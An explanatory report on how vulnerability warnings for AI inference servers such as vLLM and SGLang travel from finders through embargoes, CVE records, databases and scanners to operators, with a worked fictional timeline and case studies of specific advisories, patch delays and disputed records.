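# Vulnerability disclosure and CVE tracking for AI infrastructure: how alerts on inference servers reach operators

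## How a warning about an AI server is meant to reach the people who run it

An inference server is a program that lets people and applications use a trained AI model over a network. It loads the model's weights, the large file of numbers produced by training, into the memory of one or more graphics processors, then runs the model on each prompt it receives and sends back the output. Well-known open-source examples are vLLM, SGLang, LMDeploy and Ollama. Like any program that listens on a network, an inference server can contain security flaws, and its operator (the person or organisation that runs it) usually learns of a flaw from somebody else. A warning can pass through the project's maintainers, the bodies that assign identifiers to flaws, several databases, scanning tools and national alert services on its way from the finder to the operator.

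### What the server holds, and how operators install it

An attacker who takes over an inference server gets more than the model. The standard start command in vLLM's *Using Docker* attaches all the machine's graphics processors, mounts the folder of downloaded model weights, passes in an access token for Hugging Face (a site that hosts open models) and opens a network port. The server runs as root, the account with full rights inside its container, unless the operator chooses the ordinary user account included in the image. The same process handles users' prompts and the model's answers, which in a company can include contracts or source code. When a deployment spreads one model over several machines, the traffic between them is insecure by default, according to vLLM's *Security*, and operators have to put the machines on an isolated network.

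The warnings an operator receives depend largely on how they installed the server. An operator who installs it as a Python package, as in vLLM's *Quickstart*, fetches it from a public registry with one command. The operator's project then lists the package name and usually a version, the two things most alert tools for open-source software look for.

A container image bundles the server with its Python packages and the operating-system libraries they depend on. An operator can run one without naming any Python package in their own code, so a tool that scans only that code finds no packages to match against warnings. Vendors also build their own images. Red Hat, for example, ships vLLM in a product called AI Inference Server, which has its own version numbers. Its customers watch for Red Hat's notices and may never look at vLLM's.

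In a cloud product, the provider does most of the patching and announces it in its own bulletins. However, one entry in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* concerns a Python library for the company's AI platform that customers had to update themselves. If someone downloads a desktop program to a laptop without a security team knowing, the program's own update notice may be the only warning they get. Fixes can also come through a Linux distribution. Debian, for example, packages the inference program llama.cpp and supplies fixes to users of that package.

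### The private report, the embargo and the deadlines

This example uses Lantern, an imaginary open-source inference server written in Python. On 2 March 2026, a researcher finds that a specially built request makes Lantern run any code the sender chooses, with no password needed. One of Lantern's operators, a translation company, runs it from a container image on four machines.

The researcher acts first, by telling the maintainers that the flaw exists. Under coordinated disclosure, she does this privately and agrees with them on when to publish, so that a fix can come first. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* describes the usual channel on GitHub, where Lantern and most open-source projects keep their code. If the maintainers have switched on private reporting, the researcher fills in a form that only they can read. If they have not, and the project has no security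 policy either, she may end up searching the code's change history for e-mail addresses. Reports get lost that way, and some researchers give up and post the flaw in public.

The agreed period of silence is called the embargo. No general rule sets its length. The CVE Program, which runs the international system of vulnerability identifiers, does not require its participants to follow a particular disclosure policy, so finders and coordinators set the deadlines, two of which are common.

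CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, mediates between the people who find vulnerabilities and those who maintain the software. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It publishes sooner if there is evidence of attacks, and later if the fix requires a change to a standard or to the core of an operating system. Vendors can negotiate the timing. In its guidance to vendors, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact them, so the period runs even if a maintainer never reads the e-mail. CERT/CC may also decline a case.

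The other common deadline is 90 days, and the best-known example is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. A vendor has 90 days to ship a patch. If it does, Project Zero withholds the details for 30 more days so that users can install the patch, so a flaw patched on day 47 is described publicly on day 77. If it doesn't, the details come out on day 90, though a vendor that can finish within 14 more days may ask for a grace period, in which case they come out on day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has 7 days instead of 90. Project Zero still uses the 90-day deadline. Its list, as updated on 3 November 2026, gives reports from 30 October a deadline of 28 January 2027. The volunteers who maintain llama.cpp also ask for at least 90 days before anyone discloses a flaw publicly.

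For Lantern, CERT/CC's rule would set publication for 16 April, and a plain 90-day limit would set it for 31 May. If the maintainers finish early, they and the finder can agree to publish sooner.

A few parties learn of a flaw during the embargo. CERT/CC tells vendors, trusted experts and sometimes critical-infrastructure sites that it believes to be at risk. vLLM has an advance-notice scheme, which *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced as open only to distributors of open-source operating systems. One copy of the policy, in a derivative of vLLM's code, also makes organisations that merely use the software eligible, case by case, with private notice typically a few days before release. Early notice is meant to let distributors have their own packages and images ready on the day. Willis (2025) describes a Google Project Zero trial that also aims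 to reduce the delay in getting fixes into downstream products. About a week after each report, the team publicly names the product and the deadline, but not the flaw, so that companies which build on the product know something is coming.

The translation company is in none of these groups. It hears nothing in March.

### Triage, fix and identifier

Lantern's maintainers then triage the report, which means deciding whether it is real, how bad it is and which versions it affects. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* assigns this to a small named team, which works out a fix with the other maintainers, drafts the advisory with the reporter, and publishes it once the fixed version is out. Maintainers may misjudge a report or have no time for it, or they may fix only part of the flaw. In open-source projects the fix is also public, so a careful reader can work backwards from it to the flaw. GitHub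 offers maintainers a temporary private copy of the code for this reason, and vLLM's team commits to keeping the time between any public sign of a flaw and the release as short as it can.

While a flaw is being repaired, it needs a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a label of the form CVE-year-number that lets everyone handling the warning know they are discussing the same flaw. CVE numbering authorities, or CNAs, are authorised to assign these identifiers and publish the matching records. They include software vendors, national response teams, CERT/CC and GitHub. The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, give the CNA with the most fitting scope, often the product's supplier, the right of first refusal to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond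 within 72 hours, a supervising body must judge the case and, if the flaw is real, direct another CNA to assign one. CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and they may not base the decision solely on the type of technology, including artificial intelligence.

Lantern's maintainers are not a CNA, so they ask GitHub for a CVE number. GitHub usually reviews such requests within 72 hours, according to its *Repository security advisories*. It then reserves a number and keeps it private. This example uses CVE-1900-10001 because the CVE Program sets aside the prefix CVE-1900- for invented examples. If the maintainers had gone through CERT/CC, it would have assigned the number itself. Without a number, many of the tools used later in the process have nothing to search for.

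### The advisory, the record and the databases

On 30 March the maintainers release Lantern 2.4.1, which contains the fix. On 2 April, the Thursday before Easter, they publish a security advisory, which describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and names the version that repairs it. This is the most useful document on the route for an operator, but its weak point is the fixed version, which maintainers may leave out. If they do, GitHub's tools still alert users but have no safe version to offer them. Maintainers may also release a fix without mentioning security in the release notes, which GitHub notes is not uncommon. Operators then see an ordinary update and put it off.

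GitHub, as the CNA, now publishes the CVE record, the public entry behind the number. A CNA should do this within 24 hours of disclosing the flaw and must do it within 72. The CVE Program requires the record to contain a description in English, at least one product, the type or cause of the flaw and a link to another public source. The program recommends including the fixed version but doesn't require it, so a record that meets every requirement may not tell the operator what to install.

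Copies then spread to other databases. The GitHub Advisory Database takes in advisories from GitHub projects, the US National Vulnerability Database and several programming language communities. GitHub's staff review some of them and link each of those to a named package. Dependabot, GitHub's alert tool, sends messages only about reviewed entries, so those imported automatically from the national database trigger nothing until someone reviews them. Review and alerting can take up to 72 hours after the advisory. The review covers packages from registries such as Python's or Rust's, but no registry of container images. A developer who lists Lantern as a Python dependency therefore gets an alert around 5 April, but the translation company gets none because it only ever downloaded a container image.

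Google's open-source staff maintain a second collection, OSV.dev, which gathers entries from many databases, including GitHub's and the Python community's, in one shared format. OSV.dev's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* explains that the format ties a flaw to exact package versions or individual code changes, so a program can check whether a given version is affected without a person reading the description. Because the entries come from many databases, one flaw can have several names. A vLLM flaw from June 2026 appears at OSV.dev (2026) as CVE-2026-48746, GHSA-94f4-hr76-p5j6 and PYSEC-2026-226, and a tool that doesn't match these aliases may count it three times or miss it.

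The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs, comes late in the process by design. In CERT/CC's published route diagram, the public notice is step 9, the CVE record step 10 and the NVD entry step 11. NVD analysts can add severity ratings and the standardised product names that many commercial scanners use for matching. Entries also keep changing, so someone who checks only once can miss later updates. For example, the NVD received one vLLM record from GitHub on 2 February 2026, and on 29 June Red Hat changed it to list version 3.3 of its AI Inference Server by name.

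### What the two scores mean

Two numbers usually travel with the record. The CVSS score, from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions and a formula turns the answers into a number. A vLLM flaw in OSV.dev's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) shows how. An attacker can reach it over the network (weight 0.85), without special conditions (0.77), without an account (0.85) and without help from a user (0.85). The CVSS 3.1 formula multiplies these to get the ease of attack:

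8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The harm term comes from three more answers, about secrecy, integrity and availability. This flaw affects only availability, with a weight of 0.56, so the harm term is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. The sum is 7.48, which the formula rounds up to 7.5, "high". Although the flaw's title is "Data exposure", the score counts no loss of secrecy because the maintainers judged the exposed data useless to an attacker. Lantern's flaw is just as easy to reach but does full damage to secrecy, integrity and availability, which raises the harm term to about 5.87 and the score to 9.8, "critical".

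The CVSS base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The base score is the same for a Lantern server on the open internet and for one behind two firewalls. Operators can adjust the overall score for their own setup by filling in the optional environmental metrics.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It also gives a percentile that ranks the flaw against all others. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) described the model's design, at a time when a working group of more than 170 experts supported it. A fifth version was due on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, which trains the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that this version covers more than 318,000 CVE records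 and scores 0.633 on a ranking test, up from 0.514 for the previous version. Guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1. The company has an interest in the comparison, but it makes a fair argument against relying on severity alone. A team that patches everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more takes on over half of all published flaws, and attackers will use only a small fraction of those.

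A vulnerability can rank high on one score and low on the other. Lantern might start at 9.8 on CVSS and 0.02 on EPSS, then rise to 0.6 on EPSS a week later when somebody posts working attack code, while its CVSS score stays the same. EPSS covers only vulnerabilities with a published CVE record, so Lantern would have no EPSS score during the embargo. EPSS also estimates the odds of an attack somewhere in the world, not the odds of an attack on the translation company.

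### From the alert to the restart

Scanners turn database entries into alerts about a particular machine by listing the software they can detect and comparing it with the records. They miss vulnerabilities when the data is bad or when they can't detect the software. A scanner that reads only the top-level list of components may miss a transitive dependency, which is a component included only because another one needed it. Support for these dependencies has arrived piecemeal. OSV.dev's own scanner gained it for one Java format as a separate feature, and added Debian's data so that it could check images built on Debian. A scanner that examines the company's code but not its running containers won't find Lantern.

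In parallel, a government or national computer emergency team picks the flaws it considers serious for its country, writes a notice in the local language and sends it to subscribers. The notice makes the warning more urgent and spreads it further, but it can arrive late or name a component that the operator doesn't recognise, and the team may pass over the flaw altogether. Some European databases republish records from other sources, as GCVE (2026) does with a vLLM record that GitHub wrote. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

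The last step happens on the operator's side. A person or program opens a ticket, and someone else has to take responsibility for it. Opening the ticket can be quick. The CVE record for CVE-2026-48746 appeared at 21:57 UTC on 22 June 2026, and an automatic import opened Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48746 vllm* (2026) at 23:01. When the ticket last changed, on 29 June, its status was still "NEW".

Then the server has to restart, because a container that is already running keeps using the old image. Restarting an inference server is a bigger job than restarting a small website, since the model's weights must load again. According to vLLM's documentation, each new container also recompiles parts of the model unless the operator has kept the earlier results in a separate folder. Images built for CUDA 13, Nvidia's computing platform, need a recent graphics driver, so a security update can also require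 a driver update. Operators who add their own components build on a base image with a fixed version number, so they start the update by changing that number and rebuilding.

### Four intervals on one timeline

| Date (2026) | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 0 | The researcher sends a private report |
| 4 March | 2 | The maintainers confirm the flaw |
| 9 March | 7 | GitHub reserves CVE-1900-10001 |
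| 30 March | 28 | The maintainers release Lantern 2.4.1 with the fix |
| 2 April | 31 | The maintainers publish the advisory, GitHub the CVE record |
| 5 April | 34 | Dependabot alerts go out |
| 8 April | 37 | NVD analysts complete their entry |
| 9 April | 38 | A security company observes the first attack |
| 10 April | 39 | A national alert service publishes a warning |
| 13 April | 42 | The translation company's scanner finds the old image and opens a ticket |
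| 20 April | 49 | The company installs 2.4.1 and restarts its servers |

The time from the report to the fix, here 28 days, is how long the maintainers need. Outsiders can measure it only if the finder or the maintainers publish the date of the report.

The fix-to-disclosure interval runs from the release of the repaired version to the first public description of the flaw. Here it was 3 days, but it can be much longer. The Google Cloud library mentioned above was fixed in a version released on 16 December 2025, and the bulletin came out 66 days later, on 20 February 2026. A long gap gives users time to update before attackers read the details, which is why Google Project Zero allows an extra 30 days. The delay works best where updates install automatically. Operators who update by hand have no reason to hurry until they learn of the flaw, and if the code is open source, attackers can study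 the repair before disclosure. The interval is negative when the flaw becomes public before any fix exists.

Time to exploitation, also called disclosure to exploitation, is the 7 days from the advisory to the first observed attack. The true figure would be smaller if an earlier attack went unnoticed.

Fix to installation is the patch lag, 21 days for the translation company. Every operator has its own, and hardly any publish it.

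The last interval overlaps the two before it, and the overlap shows how long an operator ran a vulnerable server while attacks were under way:

21 − (3 + 7) = 11 days

The figure covers 9 to 20 April. It would have been zero if the company had installed 2.4.1 by 8 April, six days after the advisory. Lantern first appeared in the company's scanner results on 13 April.

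## vLLM: a project that publishes advisories and fixes

The vLLM maintainers do most of their part in warning operators about vulnerabilities. They accept private reports, publish advisories that name the fixed version, and get CVE numbers through GitHub. If an operator still receives a late or confusing alert, it is not because the maintainers failed to disclose the problem.

### A leaked address and a video decoder

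CVE-2026-22778 combines two flaws. In the first, vLLM responded to an image it could not read with an error message that contained an address in the server's memory. Operating systems load programs at random addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know where anything is. According to NVD, the leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8. The second flaw let a specially made video overwrite memory while the server decoded it. With both, an attacker could run commands on the server by sending it a link to a video.

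GitHub's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026) rates the combination critical and lists versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 as affected. vLLM requires no password by default, and even operators who had set an access key were exposed. According to the advisory, servers that don't run a video model are not affected.

The faulty decoder came from FFmpeg, a video toolkit bundled with OpenCV, the image and video library that vLLM uses. The decoder's memory flaw has its own identifier, CVE-2025-9951, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* names it as the flaw the attack depends on. GitHub's advisory describes the flaw without giving the number. An operator who had read about CVE-2025-9951 would have needed to know that vLLM included FFmpeg through OpenCV to recognize that their server might be affected. According to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, vLLM's maintainers fixed both weaknesses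 used in the attack by removing memory addresses from error messages and moving to an OpenCV release with a repaired decoder.

The advisory doesn't include the date of the finder's report. The earliest public trace of the fix is a code change of 9 January 2026, the first to clean up the error messages, according to the security company Miggo's entry on a later flaw, *CVE-2026-54236*. GitHub published the advisory on 2 February at 17:43 UTC and marked it as reviewed at the same time, so Dependabot could start sending alerts immediately. NVD received the CVE record at 23:16 that day. Its analysts later completed their own additions, but Red Hat's comparison of scores lists no NVD score alongside the 9.8 that Red Hat and the CVE record both give.

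The Python community's database was much slower. Its entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), is dated 29 June, 147 days after the advisory. A tool that read only that database could not have reported the vulnerability before then.

The repair was also incomplete. On 15 January, six days after the first change, another change added code that sent error messages to users without the clean-up step. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026), dated 17 June, records that the maintainers had applied the step at four places in one interface, while responses elsewhere still leaked addresses. NVD lists a second interface and a speech-to-text connection among them, and gives the fixed version as 0.23.1rc0, a release candidate. This flaw is less serious than the original because the leak alone doesn't run code, and vLLM had already replaced the decoder. But the leaked addresses would give an attacker with a new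 memory flaw the same help as before.

### Who decides, and who hears early

The vLLM project names the four people who triage its vulnerability reports. At least two of them, Russell Bryant and Huzaifa Sidhpurwala, were using Red Hat email addresses in August 2025, when Sidhpurwala announced the advance-notice scheme. So Red Hat, one of the largest companies that package vLLM, has people on the team that first handles these reports.

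The team sorts flaws into four classes under vLLM's *Security Policy*. Critical flaws let a remote attacker run code or take control without an account or any help from a user, and generally score 9.0 or more on CVSS. High flaws are serious but need special conditions, such as a deployment spread over several machines. Denial of service is Moderate, and minor information disclosure is Low. The leaked memory address would probably have been rated Low if nobody had connected it to the decoder.

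The team develops fixes for flaws classed as Critical or High in a private copy of the code and coordinates them with the organisations that get advance notice. It fixes lower-class flaws through public pull requests, the ordinary way of proposing a change, because it judges that public review speeds up the fixes and that these flaws don't allow serious attacks. The three changes that fixed CVE-2026-22778 were all public pull requests, and the first came 24 days before the advisory. This appears to breach the policy, though the project may have adopted the rule on private fixes after January, since another copy of the policy lacks it. A change that tidies error messages also reveals little by itself.

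The policy's severity classes conflict for some denial-of-service flaws. If anyone on the network can crash a server with a single request, the CVSS formula gives 7.5, as it did for the earlier vLLM flaw. The policy's score bands rate that as High, but its wording on denial of service makes it Moderate. Since the policy calls for fixing High flaws privately and Moderate ones publicly, the team has to use the right it reserves to decide such cases individually.

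To join the advance-notice group, an organisation needs a substantial internal deployment, an established security team with compliance measures, or a record of regular contributions to the project. It applies by writing to all four team members, who can later remove it if it leaks anything. A company with a few machines and no security staff would struggle to qualify, though it is the kind of operator most likely to need the extra days.

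### Waiting for Red Hat's build

Customers of Red Hat's AI Inference Server have to wait for Red Hat to rebuild its container image and issue an erratum, its term for a notice that comes with an update, instead of installing vLLM 0.14.1 directly. The same applies to OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for building and running AI applications, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI (RHEL AI), an operating system with the AI software included.

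Red Hat adds the numbers of its fixed builds to the CVE records. They are evidently Unix times, which count seconds from the start of 1970, because they line up with the dates of the errata. Converted into dates, they show how long each product took after NVD received the record:

| Flaw | Red Hat product | Fixed build (2026) | Days after the CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22778 (video) | OpenShift AI 2.25 | 26 February | 24 |
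| CVE-2026-22778 (video) | AI Inference Server 3.2 | 27 February | 25 |
| CVE-2026-22778 (video) | AI Inference Server 3.3 | 25 June | 143 |
| CVE-2026-27893 (remote code) | AI Inference Server 3.3 | 8 April | 13 |
| CVE-2026-27893 (remote code) | RHEL AI 3.3 | 22 April | 27 |
| CVE-2026-27893 (remote code) | OpenShift AI 3.3, first image | 12 May | 47 |
| CVE-2026-27893 (remote code) | AI Inference Server 3.2 | 19 May | 54 |
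| CVE-2026-27893 (remote code) | OpenShift AI 3.3, second image | 2 July | 98 |

The dates for the second flaw, which concerns code that comes with a model, are from NVD. For OpenShift AI 3.3, the source is *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency team.

For the video flaw, Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:3462* (2026), a critical erratum for version 3.2.2, came out on the same day as the 3.2 build. That was 25 days after GitHub's advisory and 49 days after the first public code change. If Red Hat got a few days' notice, it was far too little to have the packaged version ready on time.

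The 143 days for version 3.3 may overstate the danger. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:30089* (2026), the June erratum, lists several vLLM flaws, including one that vLLM had fixed in January. Red Hat had also shipped a 3.3 image on 8 April with a fix that first appeared in vLLM 0.18.0, well after 0.14.1. Quite possibly, the 3.3 images had contained the corrected video code for months and Red Hat was catching up on its records. Customers had no easy way to tell, and Red Hat still listed RHEL AI 3 as affected after revising the list on 29 June.

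Red Hat and OX Security also give different advice. Red Hat offers no mitigation for the video flaw because none met its standards for ease of use, wide applicability and stability. OX Security suggests switching off the video model until the update is installed. Red Hat's page also omits the line about servers without a video model, so a customer who serves only text and reads only that page sees a severity score of 9.8 and no mitigation.

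### The refusal that didn't hold

Some models on Hugging Face include their own Python code, which the server must run to load them. That code can do anything the server can do, so vLLM is supposed to refuse to run it when the operator leaves the `trust_remote_code` setting off. Since 2025, the project has had to fix this protection at least three times.

The first flaw, CVE-2025-66448, was in a shared utility for loading models. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026), the victim only had to load a model that its publisher had specially prepared. The second, CVE-2026-22807, let a model's code run while the server was starting up. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026) dates the record to 21 January 2026 and lists 0.14.0 as the fixed version. A firewall against incoming traffic would not have prevented the attack, because the code ran before the server answered its first request.

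The next two identifiers seem very likely to describe the same flaw. Two of the files that tell vLLM how to run particular models had the setting hardcoded to "on", so the operator's choice had no effect there.

| | CVE-2026-27893 | CVE-2026-4944 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering authority | GitHub | huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software |
| Record published | 26 March 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
| Affected versions | 0.10.1 up to, not including, 0.18.0 | 0.14.1 |
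| Files | "two model implementation files" | `nemotron_vl.py` and `kimi_k25.py` |
| Fixed version | 0.18.0 | none in the description |

The second record, as Rapid7 reproduces it, describes the flaw as an incomplete fix for the two earlier ones. Neither record's description mentions the other's CVE number, but they probably describe the same flaw, since both concern two model files, the same setting written in the same way, and overlapping versions. The timing also suggests this. The finder reported the flaw to huntr on 20 February, according to the entry for CVE-2026-4944 at Vulners (2026), a vulnerability database. huntr reserved its CVE number at 23:52 UTC on 26 March, and NVD received GitHub's record 24 minutes later. huntr published its own record nine weeks after that.

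An operator should treat the two as one flaw and install 0.18.0 or later. Huntr's record lists only 0.14.1, most likely because the finder tested that version. Read literally, the record suggests that moving from 0.14.1 to 0.15 solves the problem, but GitHub's range of affected versions includes 0.15. Some operators may be running 0.14.1 because February's advisory on the video flaw recommended it.

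The duplicate is also harder for a machine to read. Arawa's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) shows that huntr classified the flaw as path traversal, a different kind of mistake involving file locations, and that NVD had marked the entry "Deferred", meaning its analysts had set it aside. NVD's version, as copied in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-4944* (2026), lists no product, so scanners that match on product names can't find it. Red Hat has a separate page for the second identifier, *CVE-2026-4944*, where it rates the flaw Important and recommends loading only trusted models. That page is more useful than GitHub's description in one respect, because it names the models involved, NemotronVL and KimiK25, and operators who run neither have much less to worry about.

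Databases can clear up duplicates. GitLab's *GHSA-vrq3-r879-7m65* (2025) lists an earlier vLLM advisory under the title "Duplicate", with no affected versions. This is easier when one organisation issued both entries, because with two numbering authorities somebody has to notice the overlap and persuade one of them to withdraw its record.

### Looking for flaws with a fuzzer

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026), from a group mostly at the University of Maryland, describes a systematic search for flaws in vLLM and SGLang. It used a tool called GRIEF, a fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs and watches for failures. Most fuzzers vary a single input, but GRIEF varies a timed sequence of requests from several users, because an inference server handles many requests at once and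 shares memory between them. GRIEF changes when requests arrive, cancels some and splices sequences together, then looks for crashes, stalls and altered answers. It replays anything suspicious under controlled conditions before counting it.

The group ran it for eight hours on each server with a small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, and the developers confirmed 10. Their breakdown by type covers only 13 of the 15, eight in vLLM and five in SGLang. Seven involve corrupted answers, four slowdowns and two crashes.

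In the slowdown test, users of a vLLM server normally waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer. Then one client began sending a permitted type of request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other users' requests got any answer, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error and recovered as soon as the client stopped.

The response to the main corruption finding was messier. In one example, a model correctly answered a sum with 87 when the request ran alone, but gave 63 in all ten trials when a particular kind of request ran alongside it. The researchers attribute the error to the KV cache, where a server stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. VulDB, a vulnerability database that can assign CVE numbers, published the finding as CVE-2026-7141 on 27 April. The record links to a public bug report, which it labels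 as containing an exploit, so this flaw was not handled privately through vLLM's reporting form. A contributor, AjAnubolu, proposed a fix that clears old data from the cache.

By 25 August VulDB had marked the record as disputed. The new text, in GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), states that the proposed patch didn't work and quotes an unnamed third party's harmless explanation: vLLM groups requests that arrive together, and groups of different shapes lead to slightly different rounding. The record was still disputed in late October, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026).

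Zhao and colleagues had anticipated the rounding objection. Their tool finds the first word where two answers differ and dismisses the case if both words were almost equally likely, because rounding could then change which one is chosen. Their answers also stayed stable when an ordinary request ran alongside. However, three interfering requests with quite different text all produced the same wrong answers, which doesn't fit well with the idea of leftover data. Rounding that depends on the shape of the group would produce the same errors each time, while data left over from different requests should usually produce different ones. vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of grouping, and repeating the trials with it switched on would largely settle the question.

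Operators got poor guidance in the meantime. *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), a page from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, recommended deploying the patch that VulDB later reported as ineffective. INCIBE had last changed the page on 1 May. The record lists affected versions only up to 0.19.0, the newest the researchers tested. Many scanners will therefore stop reporting the flaw once operators upgrade past that version, although the record names no version that fixes it.

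The tally has changed since May. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026), a university news article from July, reports 16 vulnerabilities, 10 confirmed and four with CVE numbers. It also reports that one user's private prompt appeared in another's session. The paper had found no such leak of text in the bug it studied most closely.

### What 37 records say about vLLM

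Radical Notion's *vllm-project vllm Vulnerabilities* counted 37 CVE records for vLLM from 2024 to June 2026, with an average severity of 7.1. The count is a poor guide to whether vLLM is unusually insecure, because it can include the same flaw twice, as with the two model files, and a finding that may turn out to be rounding. Some flaws also start outside the project. The video decoder belonged to FFmpeg, the Host-header flaw involves the Starlette web library, and a mistake with the messaging library ZeroMQ turned up in several serving systems besides vLLM.

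The number of recorded flaws depends mostly on how hard people look and whether anyone answers their reports. Eight hours of running GRIEF turned up eight candidate flaws already in vLLM. A project can have few recorded flaws because its code is sound or because reports go unanswered. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, found ten flaws in llama.cpp but could not complete the disclosure process with its maintainers. The ten CVE numbers that put those flaws on record came from an outside company, VulnCheck.

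None of the 37 flaws was on CISA's list of those known to be exploited. This is only mildly reassuring, because the list leaves out flaws whose exploitation nobody noticed, and nine of the 37 had a public exploit.

The content of the advisories is more worrying than their number, because so many concern an earlier fix that missed something. The remote-code setting and the error messages are two examples. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) records vLLM's own announcement on 8 January that its fix for another flaw was insufficient, since it had only switched the vulnerable feature off by default. That announcement shows the project is open about its mistakes. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes a further case, in which the code for one new model fetched images and audio without the checks that the maintainers had added elsewhere after three previous advisories. vLLM keeps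 adding models and interfaces, and several of these protections work only where a developer remembered to call them.

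## SGLang: repeated public warnings about flaws with no patch

Like vLLM, SGLang serves language models, and since November 2025 it has also served models that generate images and video. Unlike vLLM's team, its maintainers left private security reports unanswered in 2026, and operators heard about the most serious flaws from CERT/CC instead.

CERT/CC published its first five SGLang notes of the year between 12 March and 30 July, covering 14 CVE numbers. The project did not reply to any of CERT/CC's messages about the flaws, and operators had no fixed version to install when each note came out.

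### Five notes in twenty weeks

| Note (2026) | CVE numbers | What has to be in use | Project notified, and reply | Patch on the day | Patch later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VU#665416, 12 March | CVE-2026-3059, -3060, -3989 | Image and video generation (3059); image encoders running separately (3060); a script that replays crash files (3989) | 4 February by the finder, 9 February by CERT/CC; no reply | None | 0.5.10, on 5 April |
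| VU#915947, 20 April | CVE-2026-5760 | Reranking, with a malicious model loaded | Date not stated; no reply | None | 0.5.11, on 5 May |
| VU#777338, 18 May | CVE-2026-7301, -7302, -7304 | Image and video generation (7301, 7302); custom logit processors (7304) | 10 March by the finder, 2 April by CERT/CC; no reply | None | None listed in June |
| VU#326070, 16 July | CVE-2026-14890 | The backup system for models split across processors | Date not stated; no reply | None | None named |
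| VU#281278, 30 July | CVE-2026-15969, -15971, -15974, -15976, -15977, -15978 | Varies; one needs a debugging port, another only a missing API key | Date not stated; no reply | None | Sources disagree |

Eight of the 14 flaws involve unsafe deserialization, mostly through pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Pickled data contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call any function, so a server that unpickles a stranger's message lets the stranger run code on the server. Several other serving systems have the same weakness. Orca Security, the cloud security company that reported the March flaws, counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that load pickled data, which helps explain why new notes kept coming after the first repair.

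Other organizations recorded at least four more SGLang flaws in 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-7669* (2026) describes one in the code that loads tokenizers, the components that split text into pieces for a model. It resembles the vLLM flaws that overrode an operator's refusal to run a model's own code. According to releasealert.dev's *CVE History*, SGLang could retry a load with that permission switched on after the operator had switched it off, without logging that it had done so.

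GitLab lists versions up to 0.5.9 as affected. Snyk's *sglang@0.5.13* has an entry for what looks like the same flaw, but the affected range begins at 0.5.10rc0, the release candidate that came after 0.5.9. An operator who checks only one of these databases could conclude that a vulnerable version is safe.

Two of the other records are minor. *SGlang Scheduler LoRA Limit Bypass Causes DoS via Assertion Failure* scores CVE-2026-10300 at 3.7, and stack.watch's *Sglang Sgl Project Sglang* scores CVE-2026-10775 at 3.6. The remaining record, CVE-2026-111391, dates from October and is relevant to whether SGLang fixed the July flaws.

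### Sixty-nine days from report to publication

A report can wait a long time, as one did in the May case. Alon Shakevsky of the security group Antiproof found three flaws that let an outsider run code on the server or write files to it. Antiproof reported them to the maintainers and later brought in CERT/CC.

| Date (2026) | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 0 | Antiproof reports the flaws to SGLang's maintainers |
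| 11 March | 1 | Orca Security publishes a flaw that Antiproof had also found and reported |
| 2 April | 23 | CERT/CC notifies the project |
| 5 April | 26 | SGLang releases 0.5.10, with fixes for the March flaws |
| 5 May | 56 | SGLang releases 0.5.11 |
| 16 May | 67 | SGLang releases 0.5.12 |
| 17 May | 68 | CERT/CC's 45 days run out, on a Sunday |
| 18 May | 69 | CERT/CC publishes its note, with no vendor statement and no patch |
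| 11 June | 93 | SGLang releases 0.5.13, for which Snyk lists all three flaws as unfixed |

Antiproof's page dates the note to 15 May, but CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) gives 18 May as its release date. The later date fits the 45-day rule, because 45 days from 2 April is Sunday 17 May and the deadline moves to the next working day.

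SGLang's page on the Python package registry lists three numbered versions between CERT/CC's message and the note, along with a small follow-up release on 8 April (SGLang, 2026). Any of these releases could have included a fix.

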